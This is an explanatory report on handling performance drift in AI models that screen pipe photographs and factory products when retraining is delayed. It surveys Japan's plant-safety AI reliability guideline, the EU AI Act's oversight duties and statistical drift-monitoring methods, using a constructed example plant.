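# Manual fallback for AI inspection when retraining is delayed: switching rules, staffing and over-reliance on the model

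## Why an inspection model can decline faster than it can be retrained

AI inspection uses a trained model to decide which pipes, parts or structures a person should look at. The model works from photographs or sensor readings, and its owner tested it under the conditions at the time. When those conditions change, its accuracy can drop suddenly, while a tested replacement can take weeks. In a manual fallback, people take over some or all of the model's judgments until a replacement is ready. It is unclear whether they can do this well, because people who have worked beside a reliable model for years may check it less and may lose the skill to replace it.

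### Screening pipes for corrosion

Maintenance engineers at petroleum and chemical plants have traditionally inspected the outside of pipes for corrosion at regular intervals, which takes a great deal of labour and requires scaffolding for high pipes. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describe an alternative in which a camera, often on a drone, photographs the pipes and a model identifies which photographs call for a visit. Engineers train the model on photographs from past inspections, each labelled with whether a visit was necessary. The Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes a real system of this kind from Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC.

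If the model flags a photograph, an engineer checks the picture, goes to the pipe if the picture supports the suspicion, and decides whether to repair or replace it. If the model passes the photograph, nobody goes to the pipe. The Liaison Council assumes that, in this use, no second mechanism corrects the model's output and no independent safety system would prevent a leak.

The example site is a hypothetical plant that photographs 10,000 pipe sections a week, of which 100 have corrosion that needs a visit. The model flags 500 photographs, including 95 of those 100, and passes the other 9,500. The five corroded sections it passes are misses (false negatives), which are real defects that the inspection passes as sound. The 405 sound sections it flags are false alarms (false positives). Recall is the share of real defects that an inspector or a model finds, here 95%.

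A missed defect is more serious than a false alarm, which only takes up some of an engineer's time. A miss leaves a corroding pipe unrepaired until the next inspection, and in some industries even one miss is too many. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), a paper on visual inspection with a person in the loop, gives the example of train wheel bearings, where an undetected defect can derail a train. The Liaison Council therefore asks owners to make the miss rate as low as possible, but only to keep false alarms within a certain range. It also warns them against demanding an error-free model, because training data are only samples of reality.

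### What changes on a site

Drift is a change in the inspected objects, the images or the conditions that makes a model less accurate than when it was tested. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), a paper on industrial models, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between input and correct output changes. Rust on a pipe newly painted blue is data drift if the training pictures showed only grey pipes. A stricter corrosion standard is concept drift, because a patch that previously needed no visit now needs one. After a change of standard, someone has to recheck the old labels, which would still be correct after a repainting.

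Most causes are ordinary events at a plant. For pipe photographs, the Liaison Council lists sunlight, weather, season and time of day. Paint and anti-rust coating hide the pipe's colour, snow covers the pipe, and drone pictures can blur. If a plant wraps a bare pipe in insulation, the photographs show the model the state of the insulation instead of the pipe. The Council's checklist also includes repairs, replaced or adjusted parts, modified equipment and ageing. For models that read sensor data, it adds the removal of neighbouring equipment, which can change the sun and wind at the spot.

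Changes in raw materials matter most where the product itself is under inspection. In a carpet mill, yarn lots, dye batches and patterns change, and the look of a sound carpet changes with them. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) therefore recommends updating the reference pictures on a schedule. A new camera can alter every picture at once, but there is little research on that case. Even *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection models that keep learning in production, does not cover changes in inspection hardware, changes in quality standards or long-term shifts in labels.

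*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) reports on two factory inspection models that performed worse in production than in development. One checked the print on popsicle sticks, and the other checked glass bottles in their packaging boxes. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that really are defective), fell from 93.2% to 45.7% on the sticks and from 93.3% to 76.6% on the bottles. A slightly damaged ink dispenser had smudged the stick prints, and the training pictures contained no smudges. In the bottle plant, the ambient light no longer suited the camera's exposure settings. The bottle model also did about as well as chance on a new defect, an open mark in the body of the bottle.

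The production images (356 sticks, 455 bottles) come from a period when the models were performing poorly, so these figures don't represent a yearly average. F1 also can't be converted into a number of missed defects. Going by the shares reported in the paper, the models still classified about 76% of the stick images correctly but only about 67% of the bottle images, even though F1 was higher for bottles.

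The models' confidence scores were a poor warning of wrong judgments. Abbassi and colleagues set a confidence threshold below which they would distrust a judgment. Wrong judgments that scored above it rose from 3.3% to 16.6% of all images for the sticks, and from 3.8% to 30.5% for the bottles.

At the example site, drift lowers recall from 95% to 80%. If the model still flags 500 photographs a week, the weekly figures change as follows.

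| Example site (constructed), per week | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Corroded sections found | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 405 | 420 |
| Photographs passed | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| All judgments that are correct | 95.9% | 95.6% |

Misses have quadrupled, but overall accuracy has changed by only 0.3 percentage points. A plant that monitors only the last row, or the number of flags, will not notice the extra misses.

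### The steps of retraining

Retraining means fitting the deployed model again on newer data, then testing and releasing it (the English text of the Japanese guidelines calls this "re-learning"). The retraining delay runs from the first sign of decline to the release of a tested replacement. Computing may not take up most of that time. One of the 18 machine-learning engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) said a retraining run took three to four hours. That engineer worked on recommender systems, where new data arrive automatically. A plant has more work to do before and after the run.

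Nobody visits the pipes that the model passes, so its misses can stay hidden for a long time. The division of labour adds to the problem. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) points out that quality engineers see a model's errors every day, but the machine-learning engineers who can retrain it do not.

Collecting new training pictures is slow because defects are rare, and pictures of them under the new conditions are rarer. The original datasets of Abbassi and colleagues contained 512 defective sticks and 598 defective bottles. At the example site, where 100 corroded sections turn up in a week, a set of that size would take five or six weeks to collect, even if staff found every one. Updating an existing model may take fewer pictures, but the most useful ones show the defects it now misses, which make up one in 475 of the photographs it passes.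 To gather 100 of them, staff would have to go through five full weeks of passed photographs. Some conditions are also seasonal, so a plant that needs pictures of its pipes under snow may have to wait until winter.

Retraining requires fresh labels, which can be slow to obtain. An engineer can label a clear photograph at a desk, but if the photograph is doubtful, somebody has to examine the pipe. That may mean putting up scaffolding, or waiting for the next shutdown if the metal is under insulation or the line is too hot to approach. Five of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed worked in organisations that regularly labelled live data because they could not retrain without it. One of the five worked at a company where a team of junior analysts did the labelling. Their labels often conflicted, and the company did not know how to settle the conflicts.

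One shortcut is to let the model label the new images itself. Abbassi and colleagues tested two versions of this. Plain retraining used all the recent production images with the model's own labels. The filtered version first removed images on which the model had low confidence, then those that differed too much from the original data, and retrained on the rest.

| F1 in Abbassi and colleagues' tests | Sticks, original data | Sticks, production data | Bottles, original data | Bottles, production data |
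|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Plain retraining | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Filtered retraining | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Plain retraining made the bottle model worse on both counts because it trained on its own labelling mistakes. Filtering helped, though less than the headline gain of "up to 14%" suggests. About 15% of the labels that passed the filters were still wrong. The production test also included images used for retraining, which may overstate the result. The engineering team's own rule required at least 90% F1 on validation data before a model went into production, and the retrained stick model fell short. Abbassi and colleagues still advise releasing it, since future prints will probably resemble the recent ones, and alerting maintenance to the underlying fault. They concede that their method cannot learn a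 new kind of defect unless it resembles the old ones. A person has to label the defects that don't.

A plant's equipment and rules can delay retraining. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) lists limited network bandwidth, data privacy and IT policies that restrict outside connections as obstacles to retraining in the cloud, while shop-floor computers generally lack the power to train a model. If a vendor built the model, the pictures must also go to the vendor. The Liaison Council includes how much data is disclosed to vendors among the points an owner should examine, and leaves the two companies to agree on numerical performance targets. If their contract doesn't cover retraining, they must negotiate it, which adds to the delay.

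Some researchers are trying to shrink this step. *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) describes a method that retrains only a small part of the network, which reduces the computing load. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* describes one that needs no retraining. Instead, a quality engineer corrects the stored reference examples that the detector compares each new item with. This method suits detectors that store such examples, which the pipe classifier does not. Where it applies, a plant would still want to test the corrected detector before relying on it.

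A retrained model has to be tested under both the new conditions and the old ones, which may return with the next season. New training can reduce a model's earlier performance, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The bottle model's accuracy on its original data, for example, fell from 93.3% to 80.2%. This loss can be avoided. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compared several detectors as they learned one task after another. PatchCore, which kept and reused old examples, lost only 0.023 and 0.038 on two standard datasets, where 0 means no loss. When the change was a drift in colour or blur, further training improved its results on the earlier images. Owners still have to check for forgetting. For models whose failure would be more serious, the Liaison Council asks for a regression test on the development datasets and, at its highest level, for tests on operational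 data as well.

In the Liaison Council's scheme, an updated model goes back to the testing and acceptance phase for approval. Quality assurance staff test it, and plant system staff and environment and safety staff review the results. An acceptance inspection follows, with a further review by project planners and field staff. For regulated manufacturing, *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* gives "weeks to months" as the total time for escalation, retraining and revalidation. This is a general statement in the paper's introduction, not a measurement.

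Many companies release a new model in stages, often running it alongside the old one at first without using its results. An engineer at a large advertising business told Shankar and colleagues that this process could take several months. On a production line, the release may also have to wait for a pause in production. Several interviewees kept an older version of the model ready to switch back to. This helps when a release is faulty, but it is a poor remedy for drift because the older version was also trained on pictures taken before the change.

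Few published figures show how long retraining takes, and most come from other industries. The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval, and none listed industrial inspection as their field. None of the works cited here measured the full time from the first sign of decline to the release of a retrained model at a plant that screens pipes.

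### Six weeks at the example site

Retraining at the example site is assumed to take six weeks, at the lower end of "weeks to months". If each week brings a different set of pipe sections, the drifted model passes 120 corroded sections in that time, compared with 30 for the healthy model.

The plant has four choices for those weeks. It can keep using the model as before and accept 15 additional misses a week. It can use the model only on pipes where nothing has changed, such as lines the painters have not reached, while people judge the photographs of the others. It can have people check all 10,000 photographs a week, instead of the 500 they used to check. Or it can stop the equipment whose pipes nobody can vouch for. Stopping reduces the danger of a leak but interrupts production, and one plant owner told the Liaison Council that an interruption caused by a defective model would mean a huge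 loss.

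## What guidelines and law require of the human check

Guidelines and laws leave the choice among these four courses to the plant owner. They focus on what the owner decides earlier, when designing the system, about whether a person checks the model's judgment before action is taken on the pipe and what that person has to do. The plant-safety guideline from Japan's Liaison Council covers this decision in detail because it determines how much proof the model needs.

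### How the Japanese guideline rates a model

An owner first judges how much harm a misjudgment could cause. Severity I covers deaths, disabling injuries and direct damage of 100 million yen or more. Severity II covers other injuries that need medical attention, and damage of at least 10 million yen. Severity III covers slighter injuries and damage below 10 million yen. Its subclass, III′, covers cases where the people at risk could easily avoid the harm. At severity IV, the owner expects no injury and only insignificant damage. If human and economic harm fall into different classes, the more severe one applies.

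The owner then determines what people do with the model's output. In column (1) of the table below, the output goes straight into operation or maintenance. In column (2), a person always verifies the model's decision. In column (3), the model only supplies information, and a person decides. The severity and the column together determine the AI safety level (AISL).

| Severity | (1) No human alternative | (2) A person confirms | (3) The model only informs |
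|---|---|---|---|
| I | * | * | * |
| II | * | * | 0.2 |
| III | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An asterisk means that this quick method is not enough and the owner must carry out a safety integrity assessment. This procedure comes from IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the engineering standards for safety functions such as emergency shutdowns. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding, or finds that the function needs none. The Liaison Council prohibits owners from giving a model any function rated SIL 2 or higher, so an owner who arrives at such a rating must redesign the system. A rating of SIL 1 makes the model AISL 1, the top of the scale. If the function needs no SIL, the asterisk becomes 0.2.

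The AISL determines how strictly the owner must build, test and maintain the model. AISL 0 requires only ordinary quality control, while AISL 0.1, 0.2 and 1 each have a stricter set of requirements than the last.

The effect of human involvement therefore depends on the severity level. At severity III, the plant avoids the full assessment if a person confirms the output. At severity II, the rating drops only if the model is reduced to an adviser. At severity I, no form of human involvement lowers the rating. The table also leaves out the likelihood of harm, which the Liaison Council assumes is always high to keep the quick method on the safe side.

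### Safeguards other than a person

Owners can also lower the AISL by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, by adding an external safety mechanism, but this cannot remove an asterisk. Such a mechanism is software or hardware that constantly monitors the model's output and limits or overwrites it when it is unsafe. For the pipe photographs, it could be a fixed rule that requires a visit to any section nobody has visited for two years, whatever the model's output.

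The owner may choose a lower severity if a safety system independent of the model, such as an alarm or an automatic shutdown, limits the harm when the model is wrong. One of the guideline's cases concerns an agitator, a machine that mixes liquids in a tank. Vibration sensors used to reveal a fault several weeks before the machine failed, and a model now finds signs of it several months ahead. Because a separate system still guards against the failure, the Liaison Council sets no safety level for the model. The plant can also fall back on its older protection if the model declines, although planners would lose the early notice.

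The owner has to show by the methods of the functional safety standards that an external mechanism is safe enough. An independent system needs the same kind of confirmation, and if the owner cannot justify its reliability, the owner cannot count it when setting the severity. A second AI model does not count as redundancy.

### Why the pipe photographs fall in column (1)

The Liaison Council puts the screening of pipe photographs in column (1) rather than column (2), even though an engineer checks every photograph that the model flags. The error to avoid is a missed defect, and nobody looks at the photographs that the model passes.

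A leak that injured a worker badly enough to need medical attention would be severity I or II. Column (1) has an asterisk for both, and for severity III as well, so the example site could avoid the full assessment only if everyone near the pipe could easily escape harm, or if no injury was likely and the damage would be insignificant.

For a model with a SIL 1 function, the Liaison Council suggests the standard's failure range as a reference for numerical targets. For a safety function that the plant needs only occasionally, that range is an average failure rate of 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. If each corroded section at the example site counts as one such occasion, the healthy model fails 5% of the time and the drifted model 20%, which is outside the range. To get back to 10%, people would have to find ten of the 20 corroded sections that the model now misses each week. A failure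 rate inside the range would not by itself qualify the model for SIL 1, because for software the standard prescribes development techniques instead of a failure probability.

A person who reviews only the photographs the model flags saves engineers unnecessary trips, but cannot catch the defects the model missed and may dismiss some that it caught. The combined recall is the model's recall multiplied by the share of flagged defects that the reviewer confirms, so it never exceeds the model's own. Suppose the reviewer at the example site wrongly dismisses one corroded section in ten. Before the drift, combined recall is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and the plant overlooks 14 or 15 corroded sections a week instead of five. After the drift, combined recall is 72%, and the plant overlooks 28.

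To qualify for column (2), the example site would also need someone to look at all 9,500 photographs the model passed, not just a sample, because the column applies only where a person always verifies the model's decision. The plant would still save some labour, since checking a photograph takes far less effort than climbing to a pipe. But it would lose most of the benefit of screening, which is that engineers can ignore the great majority of the photographs.

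### What the checklist asks owners to prepare

The Liaison Council adds a checklist for owners, and items 129 to 161 deal with keeping a model sound once it is in use. Item 129 applies at every level. It asks the owner to examine in advance how to respond when outside changes noticeably degrade the system. Other items ask whether the owner has:

- an arrangement for retraining the model and verifying its accuracy again (138);
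- plant engineers' opinion on whether the monitoring is appropriate (139);
- a plan to verify accuracy periodically on data from operation (144);
- a comparison with conventional methods or with actual results (147);
- performance targets with a margin, and a design that lets people or an AI system recognise a decline (154);
- a way to roll back quickly if a released program behaves abnormally (161).

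None of these items mentions a manual fallback for when retraining is late. The closest is item 130, on models that keep learning while in use, which suggests limiting the range of operation if quality might fall unexpectedly. A manual fallback would be a natural answer to item 129, but so would any of the four options open to the example site, including carrying on as before. Item 129 requires the owner to have thought about a response, but not to have enough inspectors to carry it out.

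Following the advice on pipe photographs can also leave the model's misses undetected. Under item 144, owners should verify accuracy on pictures taken during operation by recording the results of the visual inspections that follow the model's decisions and comparing them with those decisions. This reveals false alarms but no misses, unless the owner also has people inspect some of the pipes that the model passed. The advice for a model that predicts pipe wall thickness is better, because the Liaison Council tells owners to look for misses using the existing method of judgment and the actual condition of pipes when they are replaced.

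Involving people can loosen the monitoring requirements. At AISL 0.2, the owner must monitor for decline and misjudgments by comparing the model with operating results, as far as the use of the system permits. At AISL 0.1, this requirement no longer applies, although the general questions about periodic verification remain. A plant at severity III that turns its model from a decision-maker into an adviser therefore has a weaker duty to check whether the advice is getting worse. The owner may also leave an item unfulfilled if they explain why it does not apply.

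### Two practical examples

Owners can find more specific guidance in the cases that companies recorded under the guideline. In one case, summarized by the Liaison Council, a system from Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC inspects pipes where they rest on beams. It grades corrosion as A (response required), B (follow-up required) or C (no problem). An engineer checks the pictures of the parts graded as corroded, and inspectors still make their conventional patrols. According to the summary, columns (1) and (2) would apply if nobody confirmed the C grades.

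The patrols are the closest thing to a manual fallback in this case, and no switch to them is needed because they never stopped. If the model began to grade corroded pipes as C, a patrol could still find the corrosion, and the inspectors would have kept up their skills. But according to the summary, the model was adopted because patrols have weaknesses: the area is extremely large, corrosion is hard to notice, and the judgment depends on the inspector's skill.

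The company also expects the system to spare inspectors from examining large areas part by part. But each patrol the plant drops to save labour weakens the protection, because it leaves more pipes on which the model's C is final. The plant then moves towards column (1) even though the model has not changed. The summary sets no minimum for the patrols.

Yokogawa Electric divides the work differently. Its model predicts pipe wall thickness, and engineers use the prediction with various sensor data to decide whether to measure the wall. The measurement provides evidence that does not come from the model, but only where engineers decided to measure. Neither this summary nor the one for Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC describes people taking over while a model with declining performance is waiting to be retrained.

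### How binding the guidance is

Japanese plant owners have no general duty to follow the guideline. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent it to local fire authorities with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which it described as advice. The guideline has more weight for inspections that the law requires. According to the Liaison Council, a notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, revised in 2020, made clear that plants can use AI in completion, safety and daily inspections. It also obliges them to consider safety by referring to materials such as the guideline.

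The guideline's second edition appeared in March 2021, four months after the first. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the changes: a clearer relation to established methods of risk analysis, comments on the record form, answers to common questions, and practical examples. The revision did not add a fallback for late retraining. The guideline is based on the first edition of a general guideline for machine learning, which has since reached its third edition, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023). That document is not binding either.

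Other Japanese bodies have built on the plant guideline or set up their own schemes, and they differ in who does the checking. Under a proposal by Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022), applicants with a basic AI technology would fill in the guideline's record form themselves and submit the result. For complete inspection systems, the proposal assumes that the applicant has measured the model's misjudgment rate on trial data. The Petroleum Association of Japan's *セルフ給油所における条件付自動制御装置を使用する監視システムの実装に係る業界ガイドライン* covers AI systems that monitor refuelling at self-service petrol stations. It sets requirements for the system and for the station's operation, and an outside certification body tests whether the system meets them.

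The nuclear industry has also considered the two questions about severity and human involvement. In *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues used the plant guideline as the basis for a draft on machine learning in existing and new reactors. The main change they examined for nuclear use was to the quick method of rating risk.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

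Article 26 applies to the deployer, which for an inspection model is normally the plant. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health or safety, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

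Suspension is a firmer response to decline than anything in the Japanese checklist, but it makes a manual fallback necessary. Once the plant switches off the model, people must judge the photographs, and Article 26 does not require the plant to keep enough trained staff to do so.

Many inspection models fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that screens the pipes of a gas network could therefore come under the Act if it is a "safety component", which broadly means that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. That claim would be hard to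 defend if nobody visits the pipes that the model does not flag.

That list does not include petroleum or chemical plants. The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Software that sorts photographs of pipes already in service would not normally be part of such a product. So if the example site were in Europe, it would probably have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, and neither would a factory that uses a model to reject badly printed popsicle sticks.

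The duties do not yet apply even to the systems that qualify. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

### Credit for a check that nobody has measured

The Japanese guideline and the AI Act both give credit for a human check because the owner has arranged it, and neither makes that credit depend on how many errors the checkers find. The Liaison Council requires proof for an external mechanism and for an independent safety system, but for column (2) it requires only that a person always verify the output. Its conditions for calling an AI system reliable include sufficient testing of the AI, while human involvement appears among them only as something that limits what the AI has to achieve.

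The AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring overseers to be competent and trained and naming over-reliance as a danger. A regulator could also argue that overseers who miss most errors don't provide the "effective" oversight Article 14 requires. But Article 14 sets no detection rate for overseers and no test to measure it, although Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's own accuracy.

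The guideline's wall-thickness case shows that a human check can consist of very little. The Liaison Council puts that model in column (3) because an engineer decides whether to measure the pipe. In the guideline's diagram, the engineer decides by comparing the predicted thickness with a threshold. If the prediction is wrong, the comparison is wrong too, and nothing in it would alert the engineer. If software made the same comparison, the model would belong in column (1), and its rating at severity II would change from 0.2 to an asterisk, although the plant would measure the same pipes. Yokogawa's engineers are better able to catch a wrong prediction because they can compare it with other sensor data.

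There are reasons to credit the arrangement alone. The table is meant as a quick method, and it gives people no credit where a misjudgment could kill. A detection rate is also hard to measure in normal work. Staff at the example site who checked every photograph the healthy model passed would come across one corroded section in 1,900, and nobody would know how many they had overlooked. To measure the detection rate, a plant would have to add pictures of known defects or send a second team to inspect the pipes.

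Without such a figure, a good check and a poor one receive the same rating. Suppose two plants use the example site's drifted model, which misses 20 corroded sections a week. Both face a severity III risk and have staff review all the passed photographs. If staff find 80% of the missed sections at one plant and 30% at the other, four remain undetected each week at the first and 14 at the second. Both plants are in column (2), and both models receive AISL 0.2.

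## Noticing that the model has declined

A plant that has not measured how many defects its staff miss usually does not know how many its model misses either. It finds a missed defect only when someone visits the pipe for another reason, when the next inspection takes place, or when the pipe leaks.

Methods that track a model's error rate therefore have little data to use. Luys and Verbeke (2025) argue in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* that such methods need the true answer shortly after each judgment, which most real applications cannot supply. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays When Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto found that evaluations that ignored such delays overstated the benefit of drift detectors by up to 39.86% on a bank's transaction system.

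A plant can watch for indirect signs of decline or pay people to establish the correct result for some items. Either way, it needs to know how quickly a monitor reacts and how often it is wrong. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with sensor networks, defines detection delay as the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. It counts an alarm as false if there is no fault or the fault has not yet begun. Here, "false warning" means a monitor's mistaken alarm, as distinct from the inspection model's own false alarms.

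### Changes in the photographs

The cheapest monitoring requires no inspector. Software compares the latest photographs with a reference set from when the model was tested, and gives a warning if they differ too much. Because a photograph contains too many pixel values to compare directly, the software first reduces each photograph to a few numbers, such as its average brightness.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts these numbers into bins, often ten, and compares the share of photographs in each:

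PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of reference photographs in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of new ones. The PSI is 0 when the shares are identical, and a common threshold for a warning is 0.2. Suppose 20% of the example site's reference photographs are dark, 60% medium and 20% bright. After a sunny week, the new shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. The three terms are 0.069, 0.018 and 0.139, so the PSI is 0.23 and the software gives a warning.

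The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins:

KS = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of photographs with a value of x or less, and the KS statistic is the largest difference in F(x) between the two sets. In the brightness example, 80% of the reference photographs but only 60% of the new ones are dark or medium, so the statistic is at least 0.20. A test then gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. Monitoring software usually gives a warning when the p-value is below 0.05.

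PSI produces many false warnings when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on unchanged data, so every warning was false. PSI gave a warning on all 30 days with 50 items a day, on 12.2 days on average with 150, on 1.6 with 200, and on none with 300. Chance alone produces an average PSI of about (bins − 1) / items, which is 0.18 for ten bins and 50 items, close to the threshold. The KS test gave a warning on 0.4 days or fewer at every sample size. Singh used census income records, so the exact rates may not hold for images. The paper's tables also show identical numbers for both KS thresholds, although Singh writes that the stricter one substantially reduced false warnings.

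The KS test would be too sensitive for the example site because it has so many photographs. With 10,000 in each set, a gap of about 0.02 gives a p-value below 0.05, and a change in the weather could easily cause that. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) rejects fixed thresholds for industrial data because the data fluctuate constantly. Its method records how far earlier batches differed from a baseline and compares each new batch with that normal variation. A plant using this method needs to check that the model was performing well during the recording period, or it will treat a decline as normal.

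If the software compares each week with the week before, a coating can fade over a year without any one comparison showing much change. Luys and Verbeke call this gradual change incremental drift. A fixed reference set reveals the fading, but a set from July will differ from every week in January. Plants where conditions vary strongly by season may need a reference set for each season.

A warning that the photographs have changed also gives little idea of how much accuracy the model has lost. In *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran (2025) simulated four disturbances in photographs of metal parts. They reduced each photograph to a single number, applied the KS test, and measured how well a defect detector still worked. Their measure, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps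 the real defect enough.

| Pictures in Barberena and colleagues' test | KS p-value | mAP50 of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 84.2 |
| Changed brightness | 0.03 | 81.2 |
| Vibration | 0.03 | 76.6 |
| Noise | 0.04 | 74.1 |
| Dust particles | 0.03 | 45.6 |

The test detected all four disturbances, but the p-values were almost the same whether the detector lost 3 points or 39. Barberena and colleagues also expect subtler drift, such as a gradual change in sensor calibration, to be harder to deal with.

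*Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (Bhuniya, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to avoid warnings about harmless changes. It reduces each image to the outlines of the objects in it, so that slight changes in brightness or contrast have no effect, and compares the latest outlines with a reference set. On textile images, it gave a warning an average of 1.95 images after a change, with 12 false detections in 100 runs. When nothing had changed, it ran for an average of 83 checks before a false warning. At that rate, the example site would have about 120 false warnings a week, so it would need a much higher threshold, which would delay warnings about real changes.

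The method also requires aligned images, which a fixed camera above a production line can provide more easily than a drone. It monitors the process shown in the images rather than a model's accuracy. Repainting a pipe doesn't change its outline, so the method could miss a change that makes the corrosion model fail.

### Input drift without loss of accuracy

Input drift in industrial images sometimes does little harm, but the studies cited here do not establish how often. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested detectors under simulated and real changes, using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random defective image above a random sound one (50% is guessing). Simulated changes such as blur, noise and shadows reduced one detector's AUROC from 91.6% to 74.4%. On a different dataset, real changes in lighting, background and camera angle reduced the same detector's AUROC only from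 71.9% to 70.3%. The detector was already weak on that dataset, so its AUROC had less room to fall, but the result is a reason not to estimate real losses from simulated ones.

Research on other kinds of data treats harmless drift as a major source of false warnings. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for warning about changes that do no harm. A plant that acts on every such warning may retrain its model unnecessarily, a risk that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also raises.

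How many cases are harmless depends on how harm is defined. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, defines a change as harmful if accuracy falls by more than chance could readily explain, which is about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 test items. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so with 10,000 it would be about 1.7 points. At the example site, overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so the drift would count as harmless under this rule even though misses quadrupled. A plant therefore has to define harm by its misses.

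When a plant adopts a stricter corrosion standard, the model's accuracy falls even though the photographs stay the same, so comparing photographs will not reveal the decline.

### Changes in the model's scores and flags

An inspection model typically gives each photograph a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Monitoring these scores takes the plant almost no extra work. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a common method, which uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare the latest scores with a fixed reference set. The paper also compares embeddings, the model's internal representations of its inputs, because these can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

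*Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing* (Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues, 2023) reports a test at an Audi press shop of how many photographs are needed to detect camera faults. The test used 6,131 photographs of sound and faulty parts, some of them altered to imitate six camera faults, including blur, noise and bad exposure. The KS test on the model's scores detected strong blur with 50 photographs but needed 600 to detect all six faults. Overexposure was the hardest to detect, with a p-value of 0.55 at 500 photographs and 0.02 at 600. The figure of 600 is a rough guide because the paper gives only one p-value for each combination of fault and number of photographs.

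The example site takes 600 photographs in less than half a day. But if only one of several drones has a faulty camera, its pictures are a small part of the total, so the plant would do better to test each drone separately.

The same method detected a switch to a camera that had supplied none of the training images. It also gave a warning when Jin and colleagues removed all the defect-free parts from the test set. This would be useful if a machine began to produce defective parts, but it means the method can mistake a real increase in defects for a decline in the model. Jin and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the model lost in any of these experiments, and they left distinguishing harmful from harmless drift to later work. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) likewise concludes that a change in a model's outputs does not by itself show that the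 model performs worse.

Abbassi and colleagues found in their two factories that high confidence scores don't prove accuracy either. Engineers can calibrate a model so that, for example, 80% of its judgments with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, but Abbassi and colleagues warn that calibrated scores can become unreliable under drift. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a chart that shows when an image classifier's probabilities stop matching the outcomes. The chart doesn't require access to the model's internals, which helps if a vendor built the model, but the plant still has to find out the outcomes.

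The flag rate, the share of photographs that the model flags, is the simplest of these measures. It would reveal a camera fault that made the model flag 2,000 photographs in a week, but not the drift at the example site, where the model flags 500 a week both before and after the drift.

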